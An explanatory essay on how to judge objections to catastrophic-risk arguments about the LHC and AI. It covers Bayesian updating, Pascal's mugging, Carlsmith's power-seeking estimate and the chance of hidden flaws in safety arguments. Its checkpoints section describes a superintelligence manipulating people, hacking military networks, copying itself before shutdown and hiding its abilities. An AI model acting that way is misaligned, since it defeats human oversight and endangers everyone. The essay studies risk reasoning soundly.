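# Judging new objections to arguments about speculative catastrophic risk

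## What an objection to a catastrophic-risk argument can do

Some arguments concern events that have never happened and would kill a large part of humanity. A *risk argument* is an argument that the probability of such an event is high enough to deserve attention, and a *safety argument* is an argument that it is negligible. People have made both kinds about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some critics feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. They have also made both about artificial intelligence (AI), because of the worry that very capable systems could escape human control.

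The worst events under discussion are existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Examples in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) include a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world.

An objection to a catastrophic-risk argument is a reason to think the argument is weaker than it looked. Before asking whether a new objection is right, it helps to ask what would follow if it were, because a critic can be right about one step of an argument and still leave the conclusion almost as well supported as before.

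### Why these arguments are hard to check

An engineer can estimate how often a pump fails by counting failures, but the probability that the Earth will be destroyed has to come from theory or expert judgment, because there are no past cases to count. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) treats this lack of data as a difference of degree and compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials either, and people who manage risk routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities, since doing nothing is also a choice. This answers someone who refuses to use numbers at all, but it is a weaker answer to someone who asks how reliable a particular number is, because the shuttle engineers at least had earlier flights to learn from.

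The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains that anyone who makes a prediction presumes that no unknown factor will interfere with the known ones. Experience with familiar events gives us some idea of what tends to interfere, but we have no such experience with unprecedented events.

If a safety argument is wrong, the catastrophe itself may be the first sign of the error, which is too late to help. The absence of a catastrophe does little to show that a risk argument is wrong, because a low-probability catastrophe usually doesn't happen even when the argument is right. For example, an experiment with a true risk of 1 in 1,000 ends without a catastrophe 999 times in 1,000.

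Finally, errors in a small probability can look trivial but still matter, because the probability is multiplied by a very large loss. Few people have any feeling for the difference between one chance in a thousand and one in a million. With eight billion lives at stake, the expected deaths are eight million in the first case and eight thousand in the second.

### Credence, evidence and expected loss

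A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim, from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 80 percent confident of a claim and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. A *prior* is the credence a person holds before getting a new piece of evidence. If a reader gives a claim 0.2 before hearing from a critic, her prior is 0.2.

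Bayes's theorem gives the credence she should hold afterwards. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Metcalf (2022), in *Bayesianism*, writes it as

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(H|E) is the probability of H given E. The term P(E|H) goes by the name of likelihood, which Easwaran (2011), in *Bayesianism II*, calls confusing, and with reason: it is the probability of the evidence and not of the hypothesis. Writing the theorem once for H and once for its denial, and dividing, gives a handier form:

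odds on H after the evidence = odds on H before it × P(E|H) / P(E|not H).

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 3, a prior of 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) rises to odds of 3 to 4, or a credence of about 0.43.

The same formula shows how little we learn from a harmless outcome. Suppose someone divides her credence equally between "each run of this experiment carries a 1 in 1,000 risk" and "it carries none". If one run passes without harm, the likelihood ratio is 0.999, and her credence in the danger falls from 0.5 to about 0.4997.

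Bayes' theorem does not supply the prior. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent set of credences, while objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, and they have never settled the disagreement. This is a practical problem for unprecedented events, because two careful people can agree on how much weight each piece of evidence deserves and still reach very different probabilities.

*Expected loss* is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of eight billion deaths is an expected loss of eight million. Expected gains are calculated the same way. In *Justification and Defeat*, the philosopher John Pollock (1994) considers a lottery ticket that costs one dollar and has a one in a million chance of paying a billion. Its expected payoff is a thousand dollars, and Pollock thinks one should clearly buy it. He adds that if a person were justified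 in believing outright that the ticket will lose, no prize could make it worth buying. Similarly, someone who has shown only that a catastrophe is improbable is not yet entitled to reason as if it will not happen.

### Pascal's mugging

Maximizing expected value can also lead to absurd choices. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, told a story about this in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger stops Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, who always picks the act with the highest expected value and sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be. The mugger claims magical powers and promises a reward tomorrow in exchange for Pascal's wallet now. Pascal's credence that the mugger has such powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant, is 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet holds 10 livres,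 worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal would be giving up one happy day for an expected 100. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. All the quantities are finite, so doubts about infinite values give him no reason to refuse.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* retells the story with human extinction at stake. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is preparing a plague, and that the price of one more pint will keep the only factory able to make a vaccine in time running. The descendant gives the plague a one in a billion chance and the rest of the tale one in a million, for a combined probability of one in a quadrillion. Ten quadrillion people might yet live on Earth, so paying would save ten lives in expectation.

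Almost everyone feels that Pascal should have kept his wallet, but it is harder to say which step of the mugger's argument he should have rejected. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a sequel to the story, Russell (2022) has a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. Others would ignore probabilities below some threshold, but that rule has its own problems.

Critics sometimes object that risk arguments are a form of Pascal's mugging, in which someone is pressed to act on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for AI risk are very far from tiny. This seems to answer the objection, but it doesn't show that the claimed probabilities are correct.

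### A four-step example

A hypothetical case illustrates the possible objections. A laboratory plans an experiment, and a review panel reports that it could cause a catastrophe in four steps. The panel assigns a credence to each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The experiment creates a new material | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2. Some of the material escapes | 0.2 | 0.1 |
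| 3. Outside, it converts ordinary matter into more of itself | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4. Nobody manages to stop it | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The product is 1 in 1,000. The panel adds 1 in 10,000 for all other routes to catastrophe, which brings the total to 11 in 10,000. A critic then objects to the third step, saying that the material could not convert ordinary matter.

Real risk arguments can have just this shape. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplies six such credences to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070:

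- 0.65 that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it;
- 0.80 that there will be strong incentives to build them;
- 0.40 that it will be much harder to build safe ones than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy;
- 0.65 that some deployed systems will seek power in this way and do, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage;
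- 0.40 that this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power;
- 0.95 that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for routes that do not fit the six steps, and in May 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10 percent. He asks readers to treat the numbers as rough. When he used low and high estimates for the same six steps, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent.

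He also names some ways the method can mislead. People may fail to imagine that the earlier steps have come true, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. They may hesitate to give any step a very high credence, so each added step lowers the product. The catastrophe could also happen even if one of the steps is false. A shorter argument does not solve all of these problems, since it can hide how many separate things have to happen.

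### Where an objection strikes

The critic of the third step makes the most familiar kind of objection, which is to deny a premise. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) classifies such denials for AI. It reduces the risk argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The first premise would be false if scientific barriers or a worldwide ban on the research kept AI from becoming that powerful. The second would be false if powerful systems had goals that kept them from destroying humanity, or if people could reliably detect and disable the ones with destructive goals. The paper calls these four possibilities survival stories, and a critic who denies a premise can be asked which one she has in mind. The list may be incomplete. If it omits a way of surviving, it makes doom look more probable than it is.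 A route to disaster missing from Carlsmith's six steps would have the opposite effect.

A critic can instead challenge the inference from the premises to the conclusion. Pollock called a reason to doubt such an inference an *undercutting defeater*. If an object looks red, you have a reason to believe it is red. Then you learn that red lights are shining on it, and that red lights can make things look red when they are not. This removes your reason for believing the object is red without giving you a reason to believe it is some other colour. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to deny the conclusion itself, such as being told by the person who painted the object that it is white.

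Suppose it turns out that the panel took its credence of 0.1 for the third step from a study of some other material. That undercuts the estimate but doesn't show that the right figure is lower, and it could be higher. People who dislike a risk argument easily miss this and treat a discredited estimate as an estimate of zero.

Undercutting works against safety arguments too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates a tiny probability of disaster, the figure holds only if there is no flaw in the theory, model or arithmetic behind it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the collider. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning was very likely much higher.

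A rebuttal of the panel's conclusion would come from outside its four steps, such as evidence that the same material forms in nature all the time and does no harm. Carlsmith offers a milder rebuttal of his own argument. He suspects that visions of the future as specific as this one generally turn out wrong, whatever the merits of each premise. He also offers an undercutter, which is that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it, and he expects this to influence his thinking.

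Other objections dispute the stakes or the decision rule instead of the probability. On the stakes, Greaves notes that philosophers disagree about whether early human extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all. It plausibly would be if the value of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, but the answer is less clear on theories that count only effects on particular people, or that give relieving suffering far more weight than happiness. Someone who accepts the arithmetic in Pascal's mugging but thinks Pascal should keep his wallet is disputing the decision rule. The Distraction Argument, one of three popular objections discussed in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), probably belongs with these objections too. It is the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, and someone could make it while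 accepting every number in the risk argument.

In public debate, these kinds of objection are usually mixed together. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out the investor Marc Andreessen's case against AI risk as numbered premises. One is that the risk arguments contradict themselves, because they require a system capable enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following derails it. Another is that untestable claims are speculation, not science. A third is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, which is a rule about the burden of proof. He concludes that the risk arguments are unfounded. Even if he is right on every point, his premises remove a reason to believe AI is dangerous without giving one to believe it is safe.

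### Sincere, new, sound, decisive

People who argue about an objection are often arguing at once about whether it is sincere, whether it is new, whether it is sound, and whether it is decisive. Answering one of these questions does very little to answer the others.

Whether an objection is correct doesn't depend on the objector's sincerity. The critic of the third step might work for the laboratory and want the experiment to go ahead. Her motive may be a reason to check her claim more carefully, but it doesn't affect how the material behaves.

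Whether an objection is new depends on what has already been said in the debate. For AI, *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects sceptical positions, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has separate headings for "AI Is Just Software" and "AI Has No Body". Someone who has just thought of one of these objections can probably find a published reply. Cappelen and colleagues, for instance, have answered several critics of their survival stories, and in one reply they doubt that humanity could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than itself.

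An old objection may still be a good one, but its age affects how much it should change anyone's estimate now. If the panel had the critic's point in mind when it chose 0.1 for the third step, a reader who lowers the 0.1 in response to it counts it twice. The same applies to Carlsmith's two doubts about his own argument, which he says he has already tried, hazily, to build into his numbers.

A sound objection must have true premises and weaken the argument it is aimed at. If the critic proves that the new material cannot convert glass, her premise is true, but it does not weaken the third step, because most of the world is not glass.

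A decisive objection is a sound one that changes the probability enough to affect what should be done. Pollock's distinction between reasoning about what to believe and reasoning about what to do shows why a sound objection may not be decisive. Someone with equally good reasons for two picnic sites may as well choose at random, but a doctor with equally good evidence for two diseases should not choose a treatment that way if both diseases are mild when left alone and the wrong treatment would do grave harm. The evidence is equally balanced in both cases, so the difference lies in the consequences of choosing wrongly.

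Whether the critic's objection is decisive therefore depends partly on things she never mentioned, such as what the experiment is for and what else the laboratory could do. Even if she is right that the third step is impossible, the panel's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe by other routes still stands. With eight billion lives at stake, that is an expected loss of 800,000 lives, which would be enough to stop most experiments.

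## Testing what the objection says

A reader can test most of an objection without knowing who made it or where that person works. If the critic of the laboratory's experiment had sent in her objection unsigned, the panel could still have written it out as numbered premises and found the step of the risk argument that it contradicts. The panel could then have worked out how much of the risk argument still holds without that step, what observation would show the objection to be wrong, and whether anyone had already answered it.

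### Writing the objection out

The critic said only that the material could not convert ordinary matter. If the panel asks why, she might give this argument:

1. The material can convert ordinary matter only if the conversion releases energy.
2. The conversion would absorb energy instead.
3. So the material cannot convert ordinary matter.

Written this way, the argument is easier to check for gaps. If she worked out the energy only for small grains, she also needs a premise that large lumps behave the same way. People often leave out premises like this. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong analysed podcast interviews and found that 76 percent of the speakers' conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left out value judgments and definitions far more often than facts, so those two are especially worth checking for.

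Whoever supplies an objection's missing premise should choose the one that makes the objection strongest, because refuting a weak version leaves the strong one unanswered. This applies even when the objection is just that AI catastrophe is ridiculous. *Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument*, a forum post, tries to turn that gut feeling into a proper argument. It concludes that the argument is extremely strong, though not clearly stronger than the case for the risk. A simple version would be that most predictions that sound ridiculous to sensible people turn out false, that AI catastrophe sounds ridiculous to them, and that it is therefore probably false. A reader can then test the first premise by checking how often such predictions come true.

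### Finding the step and removing it

The critic's conclusion contradicts the third step of the panel's argument. Some critics dispute every step. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines a three-step argument in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, the result is a *superintelligence* (a system far better than people at nearly all mental tasks), and its goals lead it to kill us. An objection that contradicts no step and gives no separate reason to doubt the conclusion cannot lower the probability of catastrophe, although it may still bear on what people should do.

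Removing a step blocks the pathway it belongs to, but there may be other pathways. Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, objected that doomsday scenarios depend on a long sequence of ifs, and that the failure of any one would prevent the apocalypse. This is correct for a single pathway. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes Shermer and argues that there are infinitely many pathways to a dangerous AI, from programming mistakes to someone building one on purpose. That is a fair reply to a critic who has blocked only one pathway, but even infinitely many pathways could have a tiny total probability. In the panel's case, the four steps contributed 10 in 10,000 to the estimated risk and everything else contributed 1 in 10,000, so if the critic is right, ten elevenths of the estimated risk disappears.

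She should also be able to describe what would prove her wrong. Her objection would be refuted if a speck of ordinary matter touched a sample and turned into more of the material. Sometimes the relevant check is a calculation rather than an experiment, but an objection that fits every possible result doesn't help predict the result. The same standard applies to defenders of a risk argument. If they respond to each blocked pathway by proposing another, without ever saying how probable the new one is, nothing could count against their view either.

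### Looking for earlier answers

The computer scientist Stuart Russell grouped objections to AI risk into denial (the problem isn't real), deflection (it is real but we shouldn't work on it) and instant solutions ("can't we just" do something simple). Yampolskiy built on lists by Russell, Alan Turing and others, and believed his 2021 taxonomy was the first made specifically for AI risk. It has six categories: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. For example, the claim that we can always turn the system off falls under technical issues, and the claim that short-term concerns matter more falls under priorities. In 2023, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy regrouped the objections by the type of mistaken thinking they supposedly involve.

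These collections help readers find out whether an objection is new, but sorting objections by the mistake they make assumes that they are all mistaken. The stock replies need checking too. A common objection is that superintelligence is centuries away, so safety work now is a waste. The usual reply is that safety methods may take even longer to develop. This is a reason to start early, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is any closer than the critic thinks.

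Arguments and replies can also go out of date. The research group AI Impacts published a list of ten arguments that AI poses an existential risk. The first is that people will fail to give highly competent systems goals compatible with human welfare. One reader commented that this argument was much more convincing when it seemed hard to get computers to understand language. Today's systems learn a good deal about human motives from human writing. The comment doesn't refute the argument, because a system could understand what people want without having the same goals. But a reply written before today's systems existed would probably not address the comment.

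### Proving too much

An argument *proves too much* if the same reasoning would also establish something plainly false. The medieval theologian Anselm argued that God is by definition the greatest conceivable being, and that a God who exists is greater than one who doesn't, so God exists. His contemporary Gaunilo replied that one could prove the existence of a perfect island the same way. This kind of reply can show that an argument contains a mistake without identifying the mistake. The blogger Scott Alexander recommends it in *Proving Too Much* (Slate Star Codex, 2013) because it can defeat a complicated argument in seconds.

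An objection to a risk argument can be tested by asking whether the same reasoning would have dismissed a danger that turned out to be real. One objection is that AI catastrophe is speculation about a machine nobody knows how to build. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a version of the AI Impacts list, notes that the physicist Leo Szilard realized in 1933 that nuclear chain reactions might be possible. Physicists did not discover fission until 1938. The same objection would have dismissed the atomic bomb in 1933, when nobody knew how to build one, but two atomic bombs destroyed cities twelve years later. The objection therefore can't show, on its own, that a danger is negligible.

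It may still show something weaker. In *On Proving Too Much*, Mizrahi distinguishes three things the charge can mean. It can mean that a premise is false, if the argument's form is valid; that the form is invalid, if the premises are true; or only that the premises give some support to the conclusion without settling it. Szilard's case refutes the claim that ridiculous-sounding dangers are never real, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that they are usually not real, which allows for exceptions. Almost any objection looks foolish if we test it only against the disasters that happened, so to test this weaker claim we would need to count how often such warnings came true, including the many false alarms that nobody remembers.

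Risk arguments can also prove too much, and AI Impacts gives several examples in its list of counterarguments. One argument is that AI could empower people whose goals others would find catastrophic, but this applies to anything that empowers people. Another is that AI will have very large impacts, which tend to bring large risks. The world's electricity supply also has enormous impacts, but people don't consider power companies an existential risk for that reason.

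The test is less clear when people disagree about whether the second conclusion is false. AI Impacts notes that the argument about highly competent agents with the wrong goals seems to apply to corporations, which have not destroyed us. A reader replied that unchecked corporations could well be an existential risk, and mentioned leaded petrol, which exposed half of American adults to lead during childhood. For this reader, the parallel does not count against the argument. Others might say that corporations are a bad comparison because they consist of people. The test always relies on an analogy, and a reply like that may identify where the analogy fails, even though it can sound like an excuse, especially if it depends on a fine distinction.

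### Isolated demands for rigour

The second consistency test compares how a person treats different claims. In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), Scott Alexander imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle thief. Heraclitus tells the ranchers that nothing stays the same over time, so the cows he took can't be the ones they bought. But when he deposits his money in a bank, he expects to get it back. Alexander calls this an *isolated demand for rigour*, meaning a strict standard that someone applies only to claims they would like to reject.

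The standard itself may be reasonable. Another of Alexander's examples is a Science Czar who reviews research on the minimum wage. When economists find that it helps the economy, he tells them their statistical threshold is too loose. They meet a stricter one, and he points out that their study shows only a correlation. They run a randomized trial across the world's countries, and he worries that there may be similar unpublished trials. All of this is good scientific advice. Then a team finds a statistically insignificant trend in the opposite direction at six restaurants in Ohio, and the Czar declares the debate over. Nobody could have detected this double standard from his comments on the first three studies alone.

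To apply the test, we need to know what evidence the objector accepts for claims she likes. For example, an objector who rejects forecasts of AI catastrophe on the grounds that nobody can predict technology can't consistently say with confidence that superintelligence is at least a century away.

People who warn about AI can do this too. *Why They Disagree* sets out the premises of an argument Yampolskiy made in an interview, that nobody can guarantee permanent control over a superintelligence. He says that would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more. No airliner or power station could meet that standard, and we use them anyway. Yampolskiy's reason for treating AI differently is that we can recover from an ordinary software failure but not from an existential catastrophe.

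A difference in standards is justified when it follows from a relevant difference between the cases, and when the person applying it would keep to the same rule if it favoured the other side. Reversibility is a relevant difference, because it makes sense to want more assurance before doing something we can't undo. But this is a standard for action, so the lack of a guarantee that AI is safe doesn't make it probable that AI will kill us. Anyone who uses this standard must also count irreversible losses from giving up AI, such as a catastrophe that the technology would have prevented.

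The kind of evidence available can also matter. It is fair to ask a drug company for a trial because it can run one, but nobody can run a trial of human extinction, so insisting on one sets a standard that no warning could meet. Missing evidence should make us more uncertain about a claim, without refuting or establishing it. A higher standard may also be justified when a claim was very implausible to begin with, which is the idea behind the demand for extraordinary evidence.

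People can use either consistency test to avoid an argument. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog, quotes a teacher who used to ask students to find fallacies in real life. The students began to see them everywhere and thought that naming one was enough, but most of their examples turned out not to be fallacies on closer inspection. Anyone who accuses a critic of an isolated demand for rigour should be able to name another claim that the critic accepted without demanding the same rigour.

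### Distraction from present harms

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* takes three objections from newspapers, blogs and interviews and rewrites them as numbered premises. Torben Swoboda and six colleagues posted it as a preprint in January 2025, and the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* published it that November. Their version of the Distraction Argument is:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies frame the discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for the future.
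2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

The argument contradicts no step of a risk argument, so the dispute here is about priorities.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. They also point out that in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks. But they accept that some distraction is possible and that there may be real trade-offs.

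Experimental evidence also comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). People exposed to warnings about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about current harms. The experiment had 10,800 participants, according to Hoes, who is quoted in the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

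The objector's best reply is that she was talking about institutions. A person can worry about two things at once more easily than a regulator with a fixed budget can investigate both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiment leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. This version of the objection seems much better to me than the original, and it could be tested by comparing how agencies and funders divided their time and money before and after existential risk became a popular topic.

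Even if the objector is right about this point, it doesn't follow that people should talk less about existential risk. She also needs to show that the attention would do more good elsewhere, which depends on the probability of catastrophe that she hoped to avoid discussing. Suppose some piece of work would reduce the risk of eight billion deaths by a thousandth of its current level. The work would save 80,000 lives in expectation if the risk is 1 percent, but less than a hundredth of a life if the risk is one in a billion.

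She should also check whether she applies her standard elsewhere. Alexander criticized the journalist Matt Yglesias for opposing humanitarian air strikes on the grounds that the money would do more good preventing malaria. Yglesias presumably supported plenty of other government programmes, such as public television, that would fail this test. Similarly, most AI research addresses neither extinction nor present harms, so it is odd to demand that only extinction research give way to work on present harms. It is equally odd to dismiss work on biased algorithms because extinction would be worse.

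### Human frailty

The Argument from Human Frailty starts from the idea that AI is dangerous mainly because people are careless, ignorant, selfish or easily fooled. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it like this:

1. AI poses an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, we can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So we can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
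4. We already have other reasons to spend resources on reducing them.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.
6. So there is little need to devote significant resources to those scenarios.

This is another dispute about priorities. The first premise describes how a catastrophe would come about, but it doesn't imply that one is unlikely. Someone could accept the premise and still think the danger very high, because people have always been careless.

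Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing human failings would reduce many AI risks, but they don't think the conclusion follows. We may need to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most, and we can do both kinds of work. The fifth premise also proves too much. By the same reasoning, nobody would need to study how a nuclear war might start, because nuclear war requires human frailty and we have many other reasons to want wiser leaders and more careful officers.

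Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the first premise, because several researchers working separately might each behave reasonably and still produce something dangerous between them. The objector can reply that failing to coordinate is a human frailty too, and they think this reply has merit. But if she redescribes every counterexample this way, any harm from any technology counts as human frailty, and her premise becomes true but useless because no observation could count against it.

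The objector would do better to narrow her objection. She could list particular failings, such as skipping safety tests or handing research over to AI systems without supervision, and claim that the next million dollars would do more good spent on fixing them than on studying takeover scenarios. She would be giving up the claim that such scenarios need little attention, but people could check her remaining claim about where money does the most good.

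She also has a good answer to another of the paper's criticisms. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that we may be unable to overcome our frailties well enough, and might then need more drastic steps. But the same frail people would have to choose and carry out those steps. If our judgment is too poor for ordinary safety work, we also have reason to worry about how we would handle anything drastic.

### Checkpoints for intervention

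The third objection is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a short version of it: if a doomsday computer would be a threat, don't build one. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, mainly because of misuse.) The reconstruction is:

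1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it, its control over the resources it needs, a fully automated economy, its access to weapons of mass destruction, and our ability to shut it down.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. So people are able to prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

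Unlike the other two, this objection is about the risk itself, but it needs a premise that the reconstruction leaves out. People could be able to prevent a catastrophe and still fail to. To show that the probability is lower, the objector has to add that people will probably use at least one of their opportunities successfully. With that premise, the objection applies mostly to Carlsmith's fifth step, in which the damage grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. The decision not to build such a system comes earlier and would affect his first four steps.

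Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks, and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to shut it down. They think the decision whether to build one is a more promising checkpoint, but it requires people to recognize a dangerous system in advance and cooperate in not building it. They point out that when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

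The objector can reply that this list of abilities comes largely from the definition of a superintelligence. If we define it as better than people at everything, it is better at hacking and persuasion, but we still don't know whether such a system will appear before people have caught weaker systems trying the same things. A system that relies on money and persuasion also needs people's help. Until machines can run power plants and chip factories by themselves, a system that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity. It would therefore have a reason to keep us alive for a while, but not to leave us in charge. One refusal to pause, in 2023, is also weak evidence about what companies would do if they had clear proof of danger.

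Swoboda and colleagues also apply different standards to the two topics. They want evidence that talk of existential risk caused a particular effect when they discuss distraction, but they accept a list of things that a superintelligence could do when they discuss checkpoints. I think the difference is partly justified, because there are records of laws and investments, and nobody has observed a superintelligence. But without observations, the list is better support for the claim that the later checkpoints might fail than for the claim that they probably would.

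How much the checkpoints reduce the risk depends on whether they would fail together. Suppose there are five, and people have a 50 percent chance of stopping the danger at each. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of failing at all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. But suppose there is a 50 percent chance of something that would defeat every checkpoint, such as a system that hides its abilities until it is too late. Then the probability of failing at all five is at least 50 percent, and a sixth checkpoint with the same weakness would not help.

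## How far a sound objection should move the probability

An objection that survives these tests could still be mistaken, and even if it is right, it may remove only part of the risk. How far it should move the probability depends on how likely it is to be sound and how much risk would remain if it is. Ord and colleagues combine these two quantities in a formula designed for safety arguments, which also works for risk arguments.

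### The chance of a hidden mistake

Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument about it is sound. If X happens, then either the argument was sound or it wasn't, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not-A).

The probability that two claims are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not-A)P(not-A).

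Suppose a team of scientists calculates that some catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion. This figure is P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the team's argument is sound, because no team can fully allow for the possibility that its own argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, which brings the total to about a thousand times the team's figure. Under the same assumptions, the total would still be one in a million if the team claimed to have proved the catastrophe impossible.

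Scott Alexander makes the same point in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagines that FiveThirtyEight's election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That is the confidence inside the argument. The confidence outside it, which is what a person should bet on, has to be much lower, because programmers write bugs and staff mix up candidates more often than once in a billion times. He also quotes a creationist who calculated odds of 10^4,478,296 to 1 that God created the living cell. The arithmetic may well be correct, but the calculation assumes that the parts of a cell came together purely by chance, and the creationist didn't allow for this assumption being wrong.

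A reader's doubt about whether a safety argument is sound limits how far the argument can lower her probability of catastrophe. If she is 99 percent sure that it is sound, it can lower that probability by a factor of 100 at most, however small its estimate of the risk.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on how large P(not-A) usually is. Journals had retracted about 1 in 16,000 of the papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. Cokol and colleagues, whom they cite, estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers never get retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

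Simple mistakes are common even when lives depend on the answer. Studies of hospital drug charts found errors in 1.2 to 31 percent of cases, and a wrong dose in about 1 to 2 percent of all cases. Ord and colleagues think risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic than hospital staff and have more time to check it, but are not many orders of magnitude better. They suggest that each simple calculation has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a mistake. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

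To estimate the chance of a flaw in a particular argument, they divide it into three parts:

- The theory is the general background knowledge, such as the law of gravity. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which also heats the Earth, so his theory was inadequate.
- The model applies the theory to the case. The designers of the 1954 nuclear test Castle Bravo understood the relevant physics, but they left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
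- The calculation produces a number from the model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

The model's term in the formula depends on the theory, because a model built on a bad theory is more likely to fail. The formula treats calculation mistakes as independent of both. Suppose a reader assigns a probability of 0.999 to the theory being sound and 0.99 to the model being sound if the theory is. If the calculation has 30 steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake, then P(C), the probability that it contains no mistakes, is about 0.97. The argument then has about a 4 percent chance of containing a flaw. One collider safety paper needed about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues note that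 even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per step would add up to 0.3 percent, far more than the risk the paper had calculated.

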